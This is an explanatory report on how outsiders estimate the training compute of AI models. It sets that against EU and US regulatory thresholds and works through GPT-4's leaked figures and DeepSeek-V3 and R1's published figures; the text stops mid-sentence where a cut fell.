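# Outside Estimates of the Training Compute of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

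## How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Some developers publish their models' training compute, but others keep it secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, its 2023 language model, and the usual figure of about 2×10^25 FLOP rests on leaks and secondhand reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Outsiders claimed that the true amount was far larger.

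Researchers use estimates of training compute to track how fast the field is growing. Lawmakers have also made training compute a legal criterion, so an error in an estimate can put a model in the wrong legal category.

### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models for dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU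 governments wanted it updated and that tens of models would exceed it within months, but it was still 10^25 in the July text.

California and New York set a compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and the same rule about later training. The original RAISE Act also had a cost test, which legislators dropped to match the definition to California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's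 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's Department of Technology must first advise the legislature on whether to update the state's definition by the same date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. If the estimate is a little more than twice the true value, GPT-4 falls below the European threshold.

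### Chips and time

One direct method starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain to developers how to work out whether they pass the threshold, give it as

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of any large run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so U is always well below 1. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

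Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip. That supplies N × L in one go, since it makes no difference to the total whether 250 chips ran for ten days or 2,500 chips for one. A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number, and OpenAI did not give the format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 peaks at 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the sum is

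2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI took the chip type and the number of chip-days from OpenAI and the chip's peak speed from Nvidia's documentation, but had to assume the utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35×10^22 FLOP.

### Counting operations

The other direct method leaves the chips aside and counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires:

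C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the developer trains on the same text several times, D counts its tokens each time.

The 6 is the cost of one parameter processing one token. In the forward pass the network makes a prediction, and each parameter multiplies an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP. In the backward pass the training algorithm works out how to change the network so that the prediction improves. For this it needs to know how the error depends on the parameter, in order to adjust it, and how the error depends on the value that came in, in order to adjust the layers before it. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP. (The formula omits a cost that grows with the length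 of the input, which is minor for large models on inputs of ordinary length.)

As an illustration, the Commission takes a language model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 1.7×10^23 FLOP.

That formula suits a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token through a few blocks of parameters, called experts, and skips the rest. The skipped parameters aren't used in any arithmetic for that token, so P must include only the active parameters, those that process a given token, and this is how Epoch AI counts them. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, and 10 trillion training tokens, the correct count is 6×10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold. Someone who knew only the total number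 of parameters and used that would get 6×10^25, well over the threshold.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when the information is available, because the hardware method nearly always involves a guess about utilisation. When there is enough information for both methods, one can check the other. One of the Commission's listed examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. By the operation count, that total would mean the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest token count elsewhere in the list. It seems more likely that the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or that some of those hours went on work that 6 × P × D leaves out.

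### Missing inputs and the width of the error

When a developer discloses little about a model, the chip's peak speed is usually the easiest input to find, because manufacturers publish it. The number of chips, the length of the run, the utilisation, and the numbers of active parameters and training tokens are typically unknown. Even a published dataset size can be misleading, because a model may train on the same data more than once. One model in the Commission's list had a dataset of 61 billion tokens but went through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An outsider who assumed a single pass would have underestimated the number of training tokens by a factor of 164.

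Both formulas are products, so an error in any input changes the estimate by the same factor, and errors in several inputs multiply. Suppose an outsider knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, the duration to within a factor of 1.5 and the utilisation to within a factor of 1.3. If all three guesses are off by the full factor in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.9. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is closer to a factor of 1.9 (the square of its logarithm is the sum of the squares of the individual factors' logarithms). The errors are less likely to be independent when the number of chips and the duration come from the same leak.

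Estimators express this uncertainty as an interval. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the estimator judges well, about nine in ten such ranges will contain it. For training compute, estimators state the range as a multiplying factor, so "within 3 times" means from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Epoch AI uses three grades, shown here for an estimate exactly at the European threshold.

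| Grade | Factor either way | 90% interval around 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 | Reported figures, or a small assumption such as utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | A larger ambiguity in a key detail |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2×10^23 to 3.1×10^26 | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Epoch AI illustrates the middle grade with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported training it for one week on one V100 but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate. That grade can also cover figures from benchmark imputation, which infers compute from a model's test scores.

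These intervals are wide for judging whether a model crosses a legal threshold. A Confident estimate has to exceed 3×10^25 FLOP or fall below 3.3×10^24 for its whole interval to lie on one side of the European threshold. A Speculative estimate has to exceed 3.1×10^26 or fall below 3.2×10^23. However, Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size together, based on the most uncertain of the three, so the grade can make a compute estimate look less certain than it is.

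### Which compute counts

Some disagreements about a model's training compute are about what to include. The final training run produced the released model. Development compute also includes the experiments, tests and abandoned runs that led up to it. An estimate based on the finished model's parameters and training tokens counts only the final run. The hardware method counts whatever work the chip-hours cover. An outsider who starts from all the chips a company owns will therefore get a figure nearer to development compute, or above it if some of the chips were serving customers.

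Under the European Commission's rules for totaling training compute, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities, and not with the smaller experimental runs before it. The general rule is then to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning.

Training compute also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces, if the developer keeps that data private. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes about 6. But if the generating model has as many active parameters as the model being trained, and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes about 20 FLOP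 per active parameter for each token kept. That is more than three times the compute needed to train on the token once. An outsider who estimates training compute by multiplying 6 by parameters and tokens will leave out all the compute used for generation.

The Commission lets developers leave out several other things:

- exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards, because these help the model only through what people learn from them
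- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a parent model, when the new model learns by imitating an existing one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- activations that the chips calculate a second time to save memory.

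The last item matters for the hardware method. Recomputing every activation adds a forward pass, which raises the work per parameter and token from 6 FLOP to 8. An estimate based on a utilisation figure that includes this work will exceed the legal total by up to a third.

The Commission's list does not include abandoned pre-training runs. The general rule suggests leaving such a run out, as long as none of its parameters or data went into the released model. The much shorter California and New York definitions mention neither synthetic data nor failed experiments, so the same model could have a different total under each law.

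A developer's own estimate does not have to be exact either. The guidelines let the developer use any method, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%, so an estimate of 1.0×10^25 FLOP may represent anything from 0.7×10^25 to 1.3×10^25. The Commission allows this margin partly because the developer must make its first estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If that estimate passes the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how it made the estimate. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

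The top of the range for an outside estimate with Epoch AI's best grade is nine times the bottom, compared with less than twice for the range a developer is permitted. This difference would matter most if a developer whose model was over the threshold failed to notify the Commission. The Commission can then classify the model on its own initiative and may fine the developer, but its first grounds for suspicion might well be an outside estimate.

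## GPT-4: estimates built on leaks and secondhand reports

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did describe in the report how it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. But the compute axis of its chart was scaled so that GPT-4 equalled 1, which gave readers only the ratios.

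### Estimates before the leak

A forecaster on an online forum had already tried the hardware method in February 2023, assuming that OpenAI would use A100s, Nvidia's main training chip of the period. The forecaster used ranges of 2,000 to 15,000 chips and one to six months of training, and assumed that each chip would perform 1.6×10^14 useful operations per second, about half the A100's peak. The median result was 5.6×10^24 FLOP, and the middle half ranged from 3.2×10^24 to 9.7×10^24. By this estimate, GPT-4's training compute was probably below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU later adopted.

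The forecaster's median was about a quarter of the total that leaked in July, mostly because of the chip count. The middle of the forecaster's range was about 5,500 chips, while the leaked number was 25,000, or 4.6 times as many. Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in 2020, so 15,000 looked like a reasonable upper limit, but a reader commented that OpenAI had expanded the cluster heavily since then. The leaked run was also about 1.3 times longer than the middle of the forecaster's range, while each chip did a third less useful work. If both input ranges are treated as 90% intervals, which reproduces the forecaster's results, the forecast gave about a 5% chance of a total at least as high as the leaked one.

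Around the time of GPT-4's release, another forum user made a quick estimate that assumed 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 50% utilisation, with a rounded peak of 3×10^14 FLOP/s each, which comes to 2.9×10^25 FLOP. The GPU count came from an investment bank's note, apparently by Morgan Stanley. According to another user, the bank wrote that OpenAI was training GPT-5 on 25,000 GPUs and implied that most of them had earlier been used to train GPT-4.

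The 90 days was also a guess. The user reasoned that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on the same machine first and had finished GPT-4 in August 2022, which left three or four months at most. Someone replied that GPT-3.5 was already available in mid-March, so OpenAI had at least five months and more likely six. Training for six months at the same rate would double the estimate to about 6×10^25 FLOP.

### The SemiAnalysis leak

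The detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* in its newsletter on 10 July 2023. In the article, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that they had gathered information on GPT-4 "from many sources" and that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100 times from GPT-3. If they meant compute, the target was about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, since GPT-3 is usually estimated to have used 3.1×10^23.

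The figures themselves were behind a paywall, but not for long. By the next day someone had posted the details on Twitter and on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, as The Decoder (2023) reported. A forum repost of the Twitter thread, *GPT-4’s details are leaked*, has these figures:

- about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days
- utilisation of about 32% to 36%
- about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, in a mixture of experts with about 280 billion active
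- about 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats (two passes through the text and four through the code)
- training compute of about 2.15×10^25 FLOP.

The thread mixes summary with commentary, including the poster's own theory that OpenAI had compiled a secret dataset of college textbooks. It also contains at least one error, stating that generating one token takes about 560 trillion FLOP. At 2 FLOP for each of 280 billion active parameters, the correct figure is 560 billion.

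The leak has enough inputs for both of the standard formulas. With the A100's peak of 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s and the middle of each leaked range, the hardware method gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12×10^14 × 0.34 = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

and counting operations gives

6 × 280×10^9 × 13×10^12 = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

The leaked numbers are consistent with each other, but that isn't good evidence that they are true, because the public got all of them from one article, and SemiAnalysis may have calculated some of them from the others. Dividing 2.15×10^25 by the number of operations 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives a utilisation of 32% for 100 days and 35% for 90 days, which is almost exactly the leaked range. I think SemiAnalysis multiplied parameters by tokens to get the total, then worked out the utilisation from it.

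 In that case the hardware formula was bound to return the same total.

The chip count and the duration still provide a weak check. At the typical 30–50% utilisation, 25,000 A100s would perform between 1.9×10^25 and 3.2×10^25 FLOP in 95 days. If the token count had been, for example, three times too high, the true operation count would have implied a utilisation of only 11%, which would have suggested an error in the leak.

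SemiAnalysis later changed one of the inputs. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, gave the same 2.15×10^25 FLOP and the same 90 to 100 days, but only about 20,000 A100s, with a combined peak of 6.28×10^18 FLOP/s. For a run of 95 days, the utilisation is then

2.15×10^25 / (6.28×10^18 × 95 × 86,400) = 0.42

or between 40% and 44% over the range of durations. With a fifth fewer chips and the old utilisation, the total would have dropped to about 1.7×10^25. It stayed the same to three digits, which is another sign that SemiAnalysis got it from the parameters and tokens. A utilisation of 42% is plausible in itself, but it fits badly with the 2023 thread, where the poster called the utilisation "extremely low" and partly blamed an "absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

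An earlier rumour came in June 2023 from George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, who described GPT-4 as eight linked models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. When the SemiAnalysis details came out, The Decoder wrote that they confirmed most of what people like Hotz had shared. The totals match, but the designs differ. SemiAnalysis described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Each token passes through two of them and about 55 billion shared parameters, so roughly 280 billion parameters are active. If each token had instead passed through two of Hotz's eight models, 440 billion parameters would have been active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would have taken 3.4×10^25 FLOP. Hotz and SemiAnalysis may also have had the same sources.

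The leaked total probably leaves out some training that would count under the law. According to the thread, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on another 2 trillion tokens after the text-only stage to teach it to read images. With 280 billion active parameters, this extra training adds about 3.4×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

### Epoch AI's estimate and its error bars

Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP in its table of models above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated the figure from the training hardware and duration. Epoch AI attributes its rough knowledge of both to "secondhand reporting" in its documentation, but doesn't name the reports. The SemiAnalysis article is an obvious candidate.

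Epoch AI's total and the leaked one differ by about 2%. If they were independent, and each had a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, they would be this close only about one time in 50. They more likely share a source, so it would be a mistake to treat them as confirming each other.

Epoch AI has also given the estimate two different labels. The documentation labels it "Speculative", which implies a range of 6.6×10^23 to 6.6×10^26 FLOP. The table labels it "Low-precision", which seems to be one step better, since the table reserves "Speculative" for models such as OpenAI's o1, most of which have no number. The table doesn't give an error factor for "Low-precision", but one entry with that label, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has an estimate of 3.4×10^25 FLOP and a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26, a factor of 3 either way.

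The Speculative range is too wide to be a sensible estimate for GPT-4. With 25,000 A100s at 34% utilisation, OpenAI would have needed three days of training to reach the bottom of the range and almost eight years to reach the top. A factor of 3 seems more reasonable, and gives 7×10^24 to 6.3×10^25 FLOP. The lower end is still below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that GPT-4 used less than that and a 1% chance that it used more than the American threshold of 10^26. With the Speculative factor, the chances rise to 36% and 23%.

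Most of this uncertainty is about whether the leak is right. If the leaked ranges are accurate, the hardware method gives a narrow range of 1.9×10^25 to 2.4×10^25 FLOP. If the true total were below 10^25, GPT-4 would have fewer than 128 billion active parameters at the leaked token count, and the leaked cluster would have finished training in under 44 days at the leaked utilisation. The leak would have to be badly wrong about both the model and the hardware. That could happen if SemiAnalysis's sources were guessing, but small errors would not be enough.

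Epoch AI researchers used another range for GPT-4's training compute, 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, when they simulated whether graphics cards from 2012 could have trained the model, according to The Decoder. The range looks more like a round order of magnitude chosen for the simulation than a 90% interval. A 90% interval with those limits would nearly settle GPT-4's legal position, because they are also the European and American thresholds.

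### Figures that may share a source

Other estimates now build on the one for GPT-4. Inflection, a rival developer, reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own GPT-4 estimate and got 8.4×10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, then raised this to 10^25 because Inflection had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2. If 10^25 FLOP is 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 used 2.5×10^25 FLOP. But Inflection may have based its percentage on the same public estimates of GPT-4's compute, which would make this calculation circular.

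Epoch AI also uses GPT-4's estimated training compute as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, divided the capacity of large data centers by that estimate to get the number of such runs they could do per month. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as estimated, the number of runs would be about twice as high.

In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the training of a model with trillions of parameters at "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3×10^25 FLOP, while speaking on stage, according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. This is 1.4 times the leaked total for GPT-4. Nvidia makes the A100, so Huang could well have known what OpenAI used.

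However, in ZDNET's account Huang did not tie the number to GPT-4 or to any particular cluster. He was arguing for bigger GPUs, and the round number made it easy to compare chips. One that did a quadrillion operations per second would need 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years. Many combinations of model size and training data would give the same total, such as 1 trillion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The SemiAnalysis details had also been public for eight months by then. Huang's figure makes a total of a few times 10^25 seem normal for a model of that size, but it is little evidence for 2.1×10^25 in particular.

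### Why the cost estimates differ

Published estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $500 million, mainly because they cover different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest, and *Report on Frontier Model Training*, which starts from how much money AI companies spend and raise, gives the highest. The table also includes the price of the hardware, which people sometimes confuse with the cost of the training run.

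| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Value that the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| About $60 million | Renting the hardware for the final run | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| $63 million | The final run at $1 per A100-hour | *GPT-4’s details are leaked* |
| $500 million | Total investment needed to produce the model | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
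| $800 million | Buying the hardware | Cottier and colleagues |

The gap between $800 million and $40 million comes from depreciation. Cottier and colleagues assumed that training hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, and charged GPT-4 only for the value lost during its 95-day run, which is a little over 8%. If the A100 had been on sale for two years when the run began, hardware that cost $800 million new would have been worth about $420 million, and the run would have used up about $35 million of that. Energy would add a little more. When Cottier and colleagues instead priced models at public cloud rates, their estimates were about twice as high on average. They expected this method to overestimate costs, since large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

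The $500 million figure rests partly on leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. One reader objected that this implied about seven times the compute cost of the final run, when two or three times would be believable. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, and found that research staff made up 29–49% of the total cost of the four models they studied closely, including GPT-4. At the top of both ranges, a $60 million final run implies a total cost of about $470 million. So $500 million is possible, but only if nearly every cost was at the high end of its range, or if the money also paid for other projects.

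None of the cost estimates for the final run can confirm the compute estimate, because people calculated them from chip-hours. The $400 million figure is more useful because it comes from reports about OpenAI's finances. At $1 per A100-hour and 34% utilisation, it would buy about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had other expenses, so GPT-4 presumably used well under that. This makes the top of the Speculative range very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 used 10^25 or 3×10^25 FLOP.

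### OpenAI's 2026 measurements

In November 2026, OpenAI published new data on GPT-4 and its successors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and released the company's internal measurements as a first step. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

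OpenAI plotted these scores against the models' dates, not their compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) praised the release as rare transparency but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders can't reliably infer compute from the scores, because better data and training methods also improve a model's predictions. Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but the scores alone don't show how much of that came from extra compute.

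The chart in OpenAI's 2023 technical report might be more helpful. It shows the compute of smaller models as fractions of GPT-4's, so anyone could calculate GPT-4's compute if OpenAI disclosed the actual figure for one of them.

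## DeepSeek-V3: checking the developer's published figures

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to use both standard formulas. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company described a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips. DeepSeek divided the GPU-hours into three stages:

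| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer passages, which let DeepSeek-V3 handle up to 128,000 tokens at once. Post-training is fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the finished base model.

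The dollar figures are the GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so they aren't what the company paid. Assuming a different price would change the estimated cost but not the training compute.

DeepSeek also wrote that the table leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, which test a design by removing or changing one part at a time. The table therefore covers only the final training run. If DeepSeek's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, the ratio Cottier and colleagues assumed for other developers, the project took between 3.3 million and 11 million GPU-hours. The final run seems to have involved little waste, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

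### Checking the hours against the operations

Counting operations for the pre-training stage gives

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP

which is a third of the European threshold. Dividing by the reported time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3×10^24 / (2,664,000 × 3,600) = 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s

In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published in January 2025, the research group assumed a peak of 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s per chip and got a utilisation of 23%. Other choices of peak give very different answers for the same run:

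| Version of the H800 | Number format | Peak, FLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | 8-bit | 1.5×10^15 | 23% |
| Plug-in card | 16-bit | 7.5×10^14 | 46% |
| Full-speed module | 8-bit | 2.0×10^15 | 17% |
| Full-speed module | 16-bit | 9.9×10^14 | 35% |

The chip can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and more precise ones where errors would do more harm, so neither peak speed is exactly right. Measuring against the 8-bit peak shows how much of the chip's potential DeepSeek used. The 16-bit peak is better for comparing the run with others, because most developers at the time trained in 16-bit formats.

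*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later gave DeepSeek's own utilisation figures, 38.94% or 43.73% of the 16-bit peak, depending on the counting method. The lower figure corresponds to 3.85×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Dividing that by 38.94% gives a peak of 9.9×10^14, so DeepSeek had the full-speed module, not the plug-in card that Epoch AI had assumed.

Both of DeepSeek's figures are higher than the 35% in the table because they include attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. The formula 6 × P × D leaves attention out. The 43.73% figure includes comparisons between all pairs of tokens, while the 38.94% figure includes only comparisons with earlier tokens, which are about half of the pairs and the only ones the model needs. The difference of 4.79 percentage points is therefore half of the attention work. Subtracting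 the other half from 38.94% leaves 34.15%, close to the 34.6% that the formula gives before rounding.

Counting the computation for attention also makes the total somewhat larger. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. At that rate, pre-training took 3.7×10^24 FLOP. If the chips ran at the same speed in the two later stages, the full 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to 3.9×10^24 FLOP.

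### Was the run expensive?

Epoch AI argued that DeepSeek's reported cost was, if anything, high for a model with this design, while people who suspected the company of hiding compute thought it was too low. At 23% utilisation, the run left most of the chips' capacity unused, and a more efficient run would have needed fewer hours. If DeepSeek had secretly spent more hours training the same model on the same text, its utilisation would have been even lower.

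Epoch AI blamed the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every layer that contains experts. Each token goes to eight experts as a list of 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, and 58 layers work this way. Over the whole run, sending the tokens out to the experts in the forward pass alone would move

2 × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8×10^12 = 10^20 bytes

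With 2,048 chips each receiving 50 gigabytes per second over the network, this would take more than 11 days. Sending the results back and running the backward pass would multiply that several times, so communication could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the run. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by moving data while the chips were calculating and by steering tokens towards experts on nearby chips, which have faster links.

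This explains the low utilisation, but the exact figure again depends on which peak is used. Against the 16-bit peak, utilisation was 35%, within the 30–50% typical of large runs, so the run looks ordinary. It looks inefficient only if one expects 8-bit arithmetic to nearly double the speed, which it evidently didn't. Whichever peak is used, the reported hours were enough to train this model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so sceptics would need to show that the token count was wrong.

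### What outsiders can verify

DeepSeek released the model's weights, the values of all its parameters, so anyone can check its size. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) includes a layer-by-layer recount that also gives 671 billion parameters. The number of active parameters can be calculated from the same details. In each of the 58 expert layers, a token passes through eight chosen experts and one shared expert, each with 44 million parameters, for a total of 23.0 billion across those layers. Attention adds 11.4 billion over 61 layers, the three layers without experts add 1.2 billion, and the output layer adds 0.9 billion. The total is 36.5 billion, which rounds to 37 billion.

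The number of training tokens can't be checked from the weights. The reported GPU-hours don't provide an independent check either, because DeepSeek seems to have calculated them from the token count. It reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the published total of 2,664,000. Zhao and colleagues gave a speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day, which implies 2,667,000 hours for the same number of tokens, but that confirms only the speed. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens and halved both the token count and the hours it published, an outsider would have calculated the same utilisation.

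Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this scale. The claim would have to be wrong by a large factor to affect the model's legal status under the European threshold:

10^25 / (6 × 37×10^9) = 4.5×10^13 tokens

To reach 10^25 FLOP, the final run would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the reported number, or about 40 trillion with attention included. DeepSeek would also have had to understate the GPU-hours, because to do that much computation in the reported 2.788 million, each chip would have had to run 2.6 times as fast as DeepSeek measured.

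At the reported speed, 45 trillion tokens would have taken 8.1 million GPU-hours, or about 165 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek dates V3's newest training data to July 2024 and released the model in December, so such a run would have filled nearly all of that period. This is only weak evidence against a run of that size, since a developer can add recent text partway through or use more chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the cluster's network design could support 16,384 GPUs but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had limited DeepSeek to just over two thousand, a claim that outsiders also have to take on trust.

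Epoch AI's best grade means an estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way. With that margin, the upper limit is just below 10^25 FLOP for the simple estimate of 3.3×10^24 and just above it for the estimate that includes attention. For someone who trusts DeepSeek's token count, the uncertainty is much smaller, perhaps 20%, and comes mostly from deciding which operations to include.

### The R1 estimate and DeepSeek's answer

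Epoch AI also estimated a cost that DeepSeek had not yet disclosed. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek made it from V3, mainly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers to each question, the training program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the best ones. The first phase produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek then made R1 with fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

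Epoch AI took the number of training steps, about 8,000, and the average answer length, about 4,000 tokens, from charts in the R1 paper. The paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI used the one from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. That makes about 2.1 trillion generated tokens. Attention in V3 takes an unusual amount of compute when the model generates long answers, so Epoch AI counted 4 FLOP per active parameter for generating each token instead of the usual 2, plus 4 for the backward pass. The result was 6.1×10^23 FLOP for the first phase, or about $1 million if utilisation was the same as in pre-training.

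The later phases might have doubled this figure, but the assumed batch size might also have been too high. Epoch AI therefore kept its estimate of $1 million for everything between V3 and R1, and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

DeepSeek disclosed the real figures in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, this was the first estimate of R1's training cost that the company had released. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the batch size in the methods section and the cost in the supplementary information. DeepSeek's revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same cost in an appendix, which lists 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning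 data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Steps in the first phase | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in the first phase | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours in the first phase | About 500,000 (implied by the cost) | 101,000 |
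| Cost of all phases | About $1 million | $294,000 |

The estimate of the total cost was 3.4 times too high, which is a fairly good result given how little DeepSeek had disclosed. But it was partly luck. The real batch was 128 times smaller than the assumed one, and even with the extra steps the model wrote only about a hundredth as many answers. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, the first phase took

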